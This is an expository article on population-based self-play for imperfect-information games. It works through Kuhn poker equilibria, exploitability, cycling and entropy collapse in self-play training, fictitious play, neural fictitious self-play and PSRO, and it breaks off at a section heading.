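# Population-based self-play in imperfect-information games, and how its results compare with human play

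## Hidden-information games, mixed strategies and self-play

Population-based self-play is a family of methods for training programs to play games by having them play against copies of themselves, their own earlier versions, or a stored collection of other programs, without needing examples of expert play. Researchers often use these methods for games with hidden information, such as poker, where each player holds private cards, or the board game Stratego, where players can see the positions of enemy pieces but not their ranks. Such programs now beat the best human players at several of these games. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that Ataraxos, a Stratego program that combines self-play with search during the game, defeated the most decorated human player by a large margin. These wins don't show whether the programs also play like people, for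 example by bluffing and folding about as often in the same situations. Comparing their play precisely requires some game theory, most of which can be illustrated using a poker game with only three cards.

In a game of perfect information, such as Go, every player sees the whole position and all previous moves. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with Texas hold'em poker, where players cannot see one another's private cards and have to reason from probabilities and the betting. Games with simultaneous moves, such as rock-paper-scissors, also involve hidden information because each player chooses without knowing the other's choice.

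Theorists draw such a game as a tree. At each branching point, a player or chance (such as a shuffled deck) makes a move, and each tip of the tree carries the payoffs. An information set contains all the situations a player cannot tell apart when choosing an action. For example, a poker player who holds a Queen and faces a bet may be up against a Jack or a King, and both situations belong to the same information set. Ganzfried (2021) points out in *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* that the player must choose with the same probabilities in every situation in the set. A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action at each information set. A pure strategy always takes the same action at a given information set. A mixed strategy picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities, such as betting one time in three.

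Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins the other loses. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against given opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least a fixed average result, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does, and no other strategy can guarantee more. Equilibrium strategies don't offer this guarantee with three or more players, which is one reason so much of the theory concerns two-player games.

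### Kuhn poker

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) reduces poker to a game solvable by hand. The deck has three cards, now usually a Jack, a Queen and a King, with the King highest. Each player puts one chip (the ante) into the pot and draws one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player then either bets one more chip or checks (declines to bet). After a bet, the second player either calls by matching the chip or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player may also check or may bet, in which case the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The loser gives up two chips if somebody called a bet and one chip otherwise.

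Each player holds one of three cards and can face two kinds of decision, which makes six information sets per player and twelve in all. The right move is obvious at most of them. A player should never fold a King to a bet or call with a Jack. Betting a Queen is pointless, because a Jack will fold and a King will call. The few remaining decisions call for randomness. The table shows every equilibrium of the game in the form given by Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) in *AlphaExploitem*, where *a* can be any number from 0 to 1/3.

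| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens: probability of betting | *a* | 0 | 3*a* |
| First player has checked and faces a bet: probability of calling | 0 | *a* + 1/3 | 1 |
| Second player, after a check: probability of betting | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player, facing a bet: probability of calling | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

A bet with the Jack is a bluff because it makes money only when the opponent folds a better hand. A player will mix two actions only if both earn the same on average, so the odd-looking fractions are the probabilities that make the other player's two actions equally profitable.

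A first player holding the Jack always loses one chip by checking, since a Queen will check behind and win, and a King will bet and the Jack will fold. Bluffing loses two chips when the opponent has the King, which happens half the time. Against a Queen that calls with probability *q*, the bluff earns +1 with probability 1 − *q* and −2 with probability *q*, or 1 − 3*q* on average. The bluff's overall average is therefore (−2 + 1 − 3*q*)/2, which ties with checking at −1 when *q* is 1/3, the second player's calling rate in the table. Miao (2014), in *Sandbagging in One-Card Poker*, does the same calculation for a version that allows raises and finds the same tie at −1, along with a tie at −1/3 between calling and folding the middle card after a check and a bet.

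The ratio of *a* to 3*a* makes a second player with a Queen indifferent between calling a bet and folding. To call, that player has to pay one chip for a chance at the three already in the pot, which breaks even if one bet in four is a bluff. When the second player has the Queen, the first player is equally likely to hold the Jack or the King, and so has to bet the King three times as often as the Jack.

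Against the second player's equilibrium strategy, the Jack is worth −1 chip to the first player, the Queen −1/3 and the King +7/6. Each card is equally likely, so the value of the game to the first player is the average, −1/18 of a chip per hand. Even with perfect play, the first player loses about 5.6 chips per hundred hands on average. Kuhn attributed this to having to take the initiative.

The first player needs to bluff with the Jack only if they also bet the King. With *a* = 0, the first player opens every hand with a check, never bluffs, and still loses no more than 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. If the first player bet the King but never the Jack, an opponent who noticed would fold every Queen, and a bet with the King would win one chip, less than the 7/6 it is worth at equilibrium. A first player who always bets the King and never the Jack loses at least 1/9 of a chip per hand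 to a best response, double the equilibrium loss, even with the best possible calling rate for the Queen. The first player therefore bluffs so that the opponent will sometimes call when the first player bets a good hand. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which requires bluffing with the Jack a third of the time.

The need to bluff also depends on the size of the bet relative to the ante. Kuhn varied the bet and found that when it is smaller than the ante, the first player has a single equilibrium strategy, which always bets the King and sometimes bluffs. When the bet is larger than the ante but less than twice as large, the first player never bluffs. When it is exactly twice the ante, neither player bluffs and the game is even.

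In the standard game, a first player who never bluffs and one who bluffs with a third of their Jacks can both be playing optimally, provided that their other probabilities fit. A game may have a range of equilibrium bluffing rates, so a difference between a person's rate and a program's is not by itself evidence that either has made a mistake.

### How far a strategy is from safe

Exploitability measures how much a worst-case opponent can win, on average over both seats, against a strategy in a two-player zero-sum game. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the first player's average winnings when the first player uses policy π₁ and the second uses π₂. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as

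exploitability = [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ] / 2

The first term is what a best response earns from the first seat against π₂. The second term is what π₁ earns from the first seat against a best response. Half the difference between them is the best response's average profit across the two seats.

Exploitability is easy to calculate in rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores +1 and a loss −1. If the strategy is "always rock" in both seats, the best response is always paper. Playing paper in the first seat scores +1, and playing it in the second seat leaves the first player with −1, so the exploitability is (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the largest value possible in this game. If a player instead throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, always playing paper wins 1/2 of the games, loses 1/4 and ties the rest, for an exploitability of 1/4. Throwing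 each a third of the time brings it to zero.

In Kuhn poker, both terms equal −1/18 at equilibrium, so the gap between them is zero even though the first player loses money on average. If the first player switches to betting every King and no Jack, and calls with the Queen at the best possible frequency, the second term drops to −1/9 and the exploitability of the pair rises to 1/36.

Exploitability figures from different papers may not be directly comparable, because papers define the term differently. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) uses "NashConv" for the sum of what each player could gain by deviating, and "exploitability" for that sum divided by the number of players. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) uses "exploitability" for the undivided sum. If both players in rock-paper-scissors always play rock, exploitability is 1 under the first definition and 2 under the second.

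Zero exploitability guarantees a strategy's worst-case result but indicates little about how much it will win. Murgoci and colleagues calculate that an equilibrium strategy wins about 0.14 chips per hand, averaged over both seats, against a Kuhn poker player who folds to every bet. The best response is to bet every time, which wins one chip per hand. The equilibrium strategy wins much less because it does not adapt to the opponent.

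### Learning by playing oneself

Solving equations like those above is infeasible for a game the size of Stratego, so researchers let a program learn the probabilities. Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for learning from reward how to make a series of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a program (the agent) that acts on an environment, receives observations, and uses a policy to choose its next action. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward. In poker, the reward is the number of chips won or lost at the end of the hand. The agent never sees a list of correct moves. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) observes that an opponent with a fixed policy is in effect part of the environment, and that the optimal policy in that environment is the best response to the opponent. If the opponent is also learning, the environment keeps changing.

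Policy-gradient training is the kind of reinforcement learning that matters most here. The policy is usually a neural network whose adjustable numbers, its parameters, determine the action probabilities. After a batch of games the training program shifts those parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more likely and actions followed by low returns less so. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) traces the idea to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. In its simplest form each update is proportional to

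R × ∇ log π(action | information set)

where R is the return and ∇ marks the direction in parameter space that most increases the logarithm of the action's probability. A widely used successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), replaces R with the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action did than the policy's average in that spot, and limits how far one update can move the policy. It does this by clipping the ratio of new to old probability to a narrow band around 1. Murgoci and colleagues set the band at 10 per cent for Kuhn poker, so an action with probability 0.30 gets no further encouragement in that update once it passes 0.33.

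If the second player calls with the Queen less than a third of the time, bluffing with the Jack earns more than the −1 from checking, so the updates raise the probability of bluffing. They lower it if the second player calls more often, and leave it unchanged at exactly a third. The updates therefore give the learner no reason to leave the equilibrium mix, but the basic update does not return the learner to that mix after a small deviation.

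In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. In the simplest version, one network plays both sides and learns from both. The opponent improves at the same pace as the learner, and no human games are needed, but with hidden information the two may keep adapting to each other without settling on a stable strategy. Self-play can still work at scale. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online war game in which fog hides most of the map. The agent played only against its current self, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it was strong enough to finish first in ten consecutive weekly rankings, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Those scores are decisive, but the humans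 still won 26% and 36% of the games, and a win rate against particular people doesn't limit how well a worst-case opponent could do against the agent.

A population is a stored set of policies that serve as training opponents or go into a final mixed strategy. Straka and colleagues describe training as two nested loops. The inner loop improves one policy against a pool of opponents, and the outer loop decides which policies enter the pool, how much weight each gets and when to add new ones. In plain self-play the pool has only one member, so no outer loop is needed. Larger pools may hold past versions of the agent, policies trained to beat it, or deliberately poor players. Murgoci and colleagues added hand-written opponents who bet or fold too much, so that their agent would face mistakes it could exploit.

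A population of policies defines a second game, called the meta-game, in which each move is the choice of a whole policy. Its payoffs are the average results when each policy in the population plays each of the others. If the population consists of "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors", the meta-game is rock-paper-scissors itself. An opponent can exploit any one of these policies, but not a player who picks among the three with equal probability before each game, so a population can supply the randomness that its individual members lack.

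### Counting what people do

Statistics of human play, taken from game records, measure how often players bet, call, fold or raise in a given situation. Many are readily available for poker. *Computer Poker Research at LIACC* (2013) describes a program that classified opponents by only two numbers: the percentage of hands in which a player pays to see the flop (the first three shared cards in hold'em) and the aggression factor (the ratio of raises to calls). Larger collections of recorded hands would allow more detailed analysis, and *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) proposes a common file format partly so that researchers can use such records to model an average human player.

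The same counts apply to any player, human or not, and they can mislead. *Game Arena* (2026) tallied how often ten language models opened with a raise from the first seat in two-player hold'em. The rates ran from 52.8 to 98.3 per cent. GPT-5 mini raised most often and had the worst results, losing 94.9 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hundred hands. Grok 4 raised nearly as often, at 95.0 per cent, but won 27.1 big blinds per hundred.

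In Kuhn poker, two players can bet equally often but play very differently. A first player at the equilibrium with *a* = 1/4 bets a quarter of Jacks and three quarters of Kings, which comes to one hand in three. A player who bets every Queen and nothing else also bets one hand in three, but is making a plain mistake. The betting rate for each card would distinguish the two players, but records often lack the cards. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, point out that a showdown reveals the opponent's cards while a fold usually leaves them uncertain. Because a successful bluff ends in a fold, the record shows the bluffs that were called but misses many of the ones that worked, unless the host of the game releases the hidden cards.

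## Why training against the latest copy can cycle or collapse

Suppose an agent in rock-paper-scissors starts with "always rock", and each round of training replaces it with a best response to its current self. The first round produces "always paper", the second "always scissors" and the third "always rock" again. Each version beats the previous one in every game, so a chart of those wins would look perfect, but the agent's exploitability stays at 1, the worst possible value. Moving only part of the way toward the best response doesn't stop the cycling. *Periodic attractor in the discrete time best-response dynamics* (2019) proves that a strategy that follows its best response in discrete steps always ends in a repeating cycle.

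Bluffing in Kuhn poker can cycle in the same way. Suppose the first player always bets with the King, and the players take turns choosing best responses, the first deciding whether to bluff with the Jack and the second whether to call with the Queen. If the second player folds every Queen, the first should bluff with every Jack. Half of all bets are then bluffs, and calling breaks even when only a quarter are, so the second player should call with every Queen. Every bluff now loses two chips, so the first player should stop bluffing. Once the first player bets only with the King, the second should go back to folding the Queen. The players never reach the equilibrium, in which the bluff and the call each have probability 1/3.

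*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes self-play of this kind, in which one agent's policy stays frozen while the other adapts to it, and then they swap roles. The paper says the method's well-known weakness is that agents overfit to a single opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones.

### Cycles and forgetting

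Beating the latest version makes an agent stronger overall only if the game is transitive, which Zhang and colleagues define as meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that self-play assumes transitivity. In the simplest transitive game, every agent has a rating, and the result of a match is the difference between the two ratings. In a purely cyclic game, an agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

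For example, suppose training produces versions A, B and C, with ratings of 0, 1 and 2. On ratings alone, each version beats the one before by 1 point, and C beats A by 2. Now add a rock-paper-scissors component worth 3 points, in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. B then beats A by 4 and C beats B by 4, but C loses to A by 1. The agent's rating has risen twice, but it still loses to version A. If the cyclic component were worth only 1 point, C would beat A and self-play would work well. A small cyclic component may partly explain why plain self-play succeeded in Generals.io, although Balduzzi and colleagues note that cycles often arise in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves.

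Neural networks can also forget. A network uses the same parameters in every situation, and games against the latest copy train it only on the situations that copy creates. If recent copies never bluff, the network gets no reward for playing well against bluffers, and later updates may overwrite that skill. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota 2, calls this "strategy collapse". A few narrow tricks are enough to beat the previous version, so the agent loses its ability to handle other kinds of opponent. To prevent this, the agent played 80 per cent of its training games against the latest version and 20 per cent against past versions.

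Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, measured how narrow a strategy can be when it is developed against one opponent. They used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a shared virtual computer. Between them, the programs evolved against a single opponent could beat or tie 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any one of them beat only about 28 per cent. When each new program had to face all its predecessors, they became more general over successive rounds.

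### Gradient steps in matching pennies

Policy-gradient training may not settle down, even though it takes small steps instead of jumping to a best response. The game of matching pennies shows why. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. The first player wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time.

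Let *x* be the first player's probability of heads minus 1/2, and *y* the same for the second player. The first player wins 4*xy* points per game on average. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011) gives the gradient updates, which in their simplest form are

x ← x + 4κy
y ← y − 4κx

where κ is the step size. The first player moves toward the side that the second player favours, while the second moves away from the side that the first favours. If the steps are infinitely small, the pair (*x*, *y*) travels in a circle around the equilibrium. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, prove that in two-action games the players' average payoffs approach those of an equilibrium even if their strategies never settle.

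Real training takes steps of finite size. If both players update at once, each update multiplies *x*² + *y*² by 1 + 16κ², so the pair always moves away from equilibrium. With κ = 0.05, the distance grows by about 2 per cent per step. If the first player starts at 60 per cent heads and the second at 50 per cent, one lap takes about 32 steps and nearly doubles the distance. On the 86th step, the second player reaches 100 per cent heads. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain that each step follows a tangent to the circle and so ends outside it.

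They also show that taking turns stops the outward spiral. If the second player waits for the first player's new *x* before updating, the quantity *x*² + *y*² + 4κ*xy* never changes. In the example above, the distance from equilibrium then stays between 0.095 and 0.106 forever.

The players' average strategy does approach the equilibrium. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* that when players alternate updates and the equilibrium uses every action, the exploitability of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/*T* after *T* steps, compared with the established rate of 1/√*T* for simultaneous updates. Reducing the error to a hundredth would take about 100 times as many steps at the first rate and 10,000 times as many at the second. The average converges only because probabilities are bounded. *A Variational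 Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) analyses a similar problem with unbounded variables, where the average of simultaneous updates diverges too.

The order of updates can matter just as much for regret matching, a family of methods used in many poker programs. These methods favour actions that would have done better in the past. In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) construct a game in which one of these methods converges to an equilibrium if the players take turns updating, but leaves their strategies exploitable, however long they train, if they update simultaneously.

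A more complicated policy doesn't necessarily prevent cycling. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies two-action games in which non-linear functions, as in a neural network, turn each player's parameters into probabilities. With infinitely small steps and suitable starting points, the players still cycle, and their average play still converges to equilibrium.

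A good average is of little use if training keeps only the last network, which in the simultaneous example could be one that always plays heads. To play the average, developers have to store past policies and draw one at random before each game, or train another network to imitate the mixture.

### How a policy stops mixing

Entropy measures how random a policy's choice is. For actions with probabilities *p*ᵢ, it equals −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ bits. An even choice between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split has 0.47 bits, a 99/1 split has 0.08 bits, and a deterministic choice has zero.

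Training tends to lower entropy because one action is usually better than the others against the current opponent, and the updates shift probability toward it. They should shift it back when the opponent changes, but a nearly deterministic policy recovers slowly. Most networks produce their probabilities with a softmax function. With two actions, the average update is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, so the correction is about 25 times weaker. The agent also rarely tries the less likely action, so it has little chance to discover that the action has become a good one.

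Players using simpler learning rules also drift toward extremes. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) examines multiplicative weights, a rule that raises the probability of each action according to its payoff. Over time, the players give some actions almost no probability, even if the equilibrium uses every action. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that this happens in every non-trivial two-player zero-sum game when the rule includes randomness.

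Entropy also falls in language models that train by setting and solving their own problems. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that it fell more slowly when researchers stopped updating the model in its problem-setting role. Low entropy may do little harm on a problem with one right answer, but it can make a policy exploitable when information is hidden. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two versions of matching pennies. If the second player can see the first player's coin, a deterministic policy wins every time. If the coin is hidden, the second player has to choose heads half the time, because the first player can exploit any other policy.

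In Kuhn poker, a second player who always folds the Queen to a bet loses to every bluff, while one who always calls with it loses an extra chip whenever the opponent bets a King. A best response to any deterministic strategy for the second player wins at least 1/6 of a chip per hand, whereas the equilibrium strategy wins the second player 1/18 of a chip. A second player who never randomises therefore does about 22 chips per hundred hands worse against the worst opponent than the equilibrium strategy would. Rudolph and colleagues observe that some algorithms that learn the value of each action cannot represent a mixed policy, so they cannot reach low exploitability in many games.

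Players don't always need to randomize in games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues found a deterministic strategy that guarantees the first player a win in 3×3 Dark Hex, a connection game in which players can't see each other's moves. They suspect that no such strategy exists on a 4×4 board.

Even if an agent finds the right mix, noise can push it off again. In the hidden version of matching pennies, heads and tails are equally good against an equilibrium opponent, so the true advantage of heads is zero. Fan and Farina show that the estimator normally used with PPO can still give heads a score of +1 or −1, depending on which side the opponent chose. In single-agent problems, much of this randomness fades as the agent learns, but here the players must keep randomising to stay at equilibrium. In medium-sized games, Fan and Farina's less noisy estimator cut exploitability by more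 than 15 per cent compared with tuned alternatives. A more common remedy is to penalise policies for becoming too predictable.

### Taking away a player's choices

*A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Kujur, 2026) measures how much a completely predictable player loses to an opponent that keeps learning. The main experiment used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action at each information set. The program usually took the action with the highest value but chose at random 15 per cent of the time. It played both seats of Kuhn poker for 20,000 hands, and Kujur removed the first player's option to bet halfway through.

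Kuhn poker programs treat calling and betting as the same action. Removing that action everywhere therefore forces the first player to check every hand and fold to every bet. In a milder version, Kujur removed only the opening bet, so the first player could still call or fold after checking.

| Condition | First player's average result, chips per hand |
|---|---|
| Before the change | −0.041 |
| No choices left | −0.926 |
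| One choice left | −0.065 |
| No choices left, learning frozen at the change | −0.141 |
| No choices left, fixed equilibrium opponent | −0.228 |

The first three results are averages over 20 runs, and the two controls used five runs each. Most of the figures follow from simple arithmetic. The best response to a player who always checks and folds is to bet every hand, which wins one chip each time. The Q-learning opponent fails to bet in 7.5 per cent of hands because it sometimes moves at random. Those hands go to a showdown and break even on average, so the player's expected result is −0.925 chips per hand. Against an equilibrium opponent, which after a check bets only its Kings and a third of its Jacks, the expected result is −2/9, or about −0.222. The opponent's ability to adapt therefore roughly quadruples the loss.

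Kujur attributes the collapse to co-adaptation, but a player with no choices cannot adapt, and will lose heavily to any opponent who notices this. Kujur also proves that the final strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the altered game. The program therefore solved a very unfair game correctly, which doesn't show that an agent free to choose would collapse in the same way. The experiment also doesn't test forgetting or falling entropy in the losing player. Rewarding entropy made no measurable difference, as expected when a player has nothing left to randomise.

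The result with one choice left is also less surprising than it looks, because the first player never needs an opening bet to play at equilibrium. Removing that bet leaves the value of the game at −1/18, or about −0.056. The experiment compares a game worth −1 with one worth −0.056, and it doesn't establish that keeping any single choice would offer the same protection. In Kujur's theory, the benefit depends on how often the player reaches that choice and how much it is worth.

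Other algorithms gave different results. A neural-network version of Q-learning lost 0.994 chips per hand, while REINFORCE and PPO lost 0.500. Kujur suggests that softmax limited the losses of REINFORCE and PPO by keeping their policies from becoming fully deterministic. But the first player would also lose 0.500 to someone who bet at random half the time, so the opponents may have learned very little.

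Kujur also tried training with a population, using a method that repeatedly adds best responses to a stored set of policies. The first player's result worsened as the population grew, from −0.275 with three policies to −0.418 with five and −0.598 with fifteen, although the paper says that larger populations steadily improve it. All three results are better than the −0.927 reported for ordinary self-play, though the five-policy result comes from only three runs. Results may worsen with population size because a larger population gives the opponent more chances to discover that it should bet every hand. If so, the smallest population did best only because its opponents were the weakest.

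## Building a population by repeated best responses

Training methods that repeatedly add best responses to a stored set of policies go back to fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. An agent that responds only to its opponent's latest policy can cycle through the same policies. In fictitious play, each new policy is a best response to the average of all the opponent's earlier policies, so the old ones continue to influence training.

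### Fictitious play

Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, describes rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock and break ties the same way. Each plays rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. Each run is two rounds longer than the last because it takes more rounds to outweigh the growing history.

After nine rounds, each player has chosen rock once, paper three times and scissors five times. The best response to that mix is rock, which wins 5/9 of the time and loses 3/9, so the exploitability of the average is 2/9. After 900 rounds the counts are 280, 300 and 320, and exploitability is 1/45, or about 0.022, so a hundred times as many rounds have cut it by a factor of ten. As with the gradient steps in matching pennies, only the average improves, and each player will play the same move in the next 61 rounds.

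Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average approaches equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that exploitability shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t* after *t* rounds, as it does above. Wang disproved this with a game of ten actions per player in which exploitability shrinks only as 1/*t*^(1/3). In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then constructed, for every whole number *k* ≥ 2, a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which it shrinks only as 1/*t*^(1/*k*). With 20 actions per player, *k* is 4, and cutting exploitability to a tenth eventually takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

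Abernethy and colleagues designed these games to make fictitious play converge slowly, so they don't show that it converges slowly in poker. The slowness seems to come from moving in discrete steps. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges at a rate of 1/*t*.

### Action frequencies of a mixture

Averaging policies is easy in rock-paper-scissors, where each player makes one decision. In longer games, a program usually plays a mixture by secretly drawing one policy at random before each game and following it to the end. The opponent sees only the actions, so it can't distinguish the mixture from a single mixed strategy. That strategy's action frequencies are generally not the plain average of the policies' frequencies, because some policies reach a given information set more often than others.

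Suppose the program draws policy πₖ with probability *w*ₖ. Let *x*ₖ(*s*) be the product of the probabilities that πₖ gives to the player's own earlier actions on the way to information set *s*. The probability of drawing πₖ and then reaching *s* is *w*ₖ*x*ₖ(*s*), multiplied by a factor for the cards and the opponent's actions. That factor is the same for every policy in the mixture, provided the player remembers everything they have seen and done, so it cancels. Once the game has reached *s*, the probability that the program is using πₖ is therefore

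*w*ₖ*x*ₖ(*s*) / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ(*s*)

and weighting each policy's action probabilities by this gives

frequency of action *a* at *s* = Σₖ *w*ₖ*x*ₖ(*s*)πₖ(*a* | *s*) / Σₖ *w*ₖ*x*ₖ(*s*)

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, use the same formula for mixing two strategies.

Suppose a program plays first in Kuhn poker and, before each hand, chooses between two flawed policies with equal probability. Policy A checks every Queen and folds if the opponent then bets. Policy B bets 80 per cent of its Queens, checks the rest, and calls if the opponent then bets. When the program has checked a Queen and faces a bet, it calls one time in six, because A reaches that decision five times as often as B. The calculation is (0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1/6. An unweighted average of the two policies at that decision gives a calling frequency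 of one half, which is correct only for a different strategy, in which the program draws a new policy before every decision.

At a player's first decision in a game, *x*ₖ is 1 for every policy, so the plain average is correct. Records that pool many people's hands are automatically weighted the same way, because someone who rarely checks a Queen contributes few of the decisions that follow a check.

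### Neural fictitious self-play

Large games make it impractical to compute exact best responses or to keep a separate copy of every past policy. Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) replaces both with neural networks. Each agent has two:

- The best-response network uses Q-learning to find an approximate best response to the opponents' average play.
- The average-policy network learns to imitate what the agent's own best-response network has done over the whole of training. Its output is the agent's estimate of its average strategy, and so of the equilibrium.

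Each network learns from its own memory. In the experiments on a small poker game, the best-response network trained on the latest 200,000 recorded steps of play. The average-policy network trained on up to two million of the agent's past best-response actions, sampled so that each one since the start of training was equally likely to be in the memory. These actions come from complete hands, so past policies that reached an information set more often contribute more examples there. The network therefore learns the weighted frequencies derived above without calculating *x*ₖ.

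Before each hand, the agent chooses the best-response network with probability 0.1 (the mixing parameter) and the average-policy network otherwise. Opponents therefore face mostly average play, as fictitious play requires, while about one hand in ten provides new best-response actions for the average-policy network to imitate. Progress stalled when the parameter was set to 0.5.

The small game was Leduc poker, which has a six-card deck (two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings), two rounds of betting and one shared card. NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06. A version of fictitious play that stores the whole game in a table typically needs about 1,000 passes through the game to do as well. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the agent's most recent actions in the second memory, training diverged. An agent they trained with the best-response network alone was highly exploitable, as expected of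 a nearly deterministic player in this game, but its average play didn't approach equilibrium either. They attributed this to the narrow and repetitive experience that such an agent generates.

They then trained NFSP on limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet. Against the three best programs from a 2014 computer poker competition, it lost 5.2, 1.7 and 1.4 big blinds per hundred hands, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 75. This was impressive in 2016 for an agent with no built-in poker knowledge, although other researchers had already essentially solved the game with different methods.

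Those results came from a deterministic version, which always took the action with the highest probability in the average-policy network's output. The version that sampled actions from the network's probabilities lost about 5 big blinds per hundred hands to one of the three programs, while the deterministic version lost about 2. A deterministic player either always bluffs or never bluffs at a given information set, so its win rates are not evidence that the network had learned the right bluffing frequencies.

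### Double oracle and PSRO

Fictitious play gives every past policy the same weight, including the early blunders. The double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, chooses the weights by solving the meta-game. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response, and each of the two players has one. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which use reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses in games too large for exact ones. Starting with one policy per player, often one that acts at random, the algorithm works as follows:

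1. Fill in the meta-game table by playing each stored policy against each of the opponent's and recording the average results.
2. Solve the table, which gives each player a set of probabilities for choosing among their stored policies.
3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the other player's solution.
4. Add the new policies to the population.
5. Repeat until no new policy does better than the current solution.

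If the best responses are exact and neither player can improve, the current solution is an equilibrium of the full game as well as of the payoff table. The table below shows what happens in rock-paper-scissors if both players start with only rock.

| Stored policies | Solution of the meta-game | Exploitability of the solution | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | Scissors |
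| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 | None |

The first two additions are the same as in the endless cycle of best responses. The cycle then breaks because rock is still in the population, and any solution that relied too heavily on scissors would lose to rock. Exploitability doesn't fall until the last policy is added, so an unfinished population may be no harder to exploit than the policy it started with.

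PSRO also ends the cycle in Kuhn poker between bluffing with the Jack and calling with the Queen. Suppose again that the first player always bets the King, and that the players begin with "never bluff" and "always fold". The first player adds "always bluff", which becomes that player's solution, and the second player then adds "always call". With all four policies in the table, the first player draws "always bluff" a third of the time and the second draws "always call" a third of the time. These are the equilibrium frequencies, even though every policy in the population is deterministic.

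Lanctot and colleagues show that several older methods differ from PSRO only in how they choose the weights in step 2. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives repeated best responses, which can cycle. Equal weights give fictitious play, and weights from an equilibrium of the table give double oracle. Training against an exact equilibrium can work poorly, because the new policy gets no practice in situations that the equilibrium never reaches. Lanctot and colleagues therefore also tried rules that keep at least a small probability on every stored policy. AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, used a related procedure with a more structured league of agents.

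In Leduc poker, PSRO's exploitability fell faster than NFSP's at first, but NFSP's ended lower. PSRO won more against fixed, weaker opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest NFSP learns more accurate probabilities for decisions late in a hand, whereas PSRO can only adjust how often it uses each complete policy. They think PSRO's policies do well against weak players because each policy is trained specifically to find flaws in others' play.

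### The cost of each step

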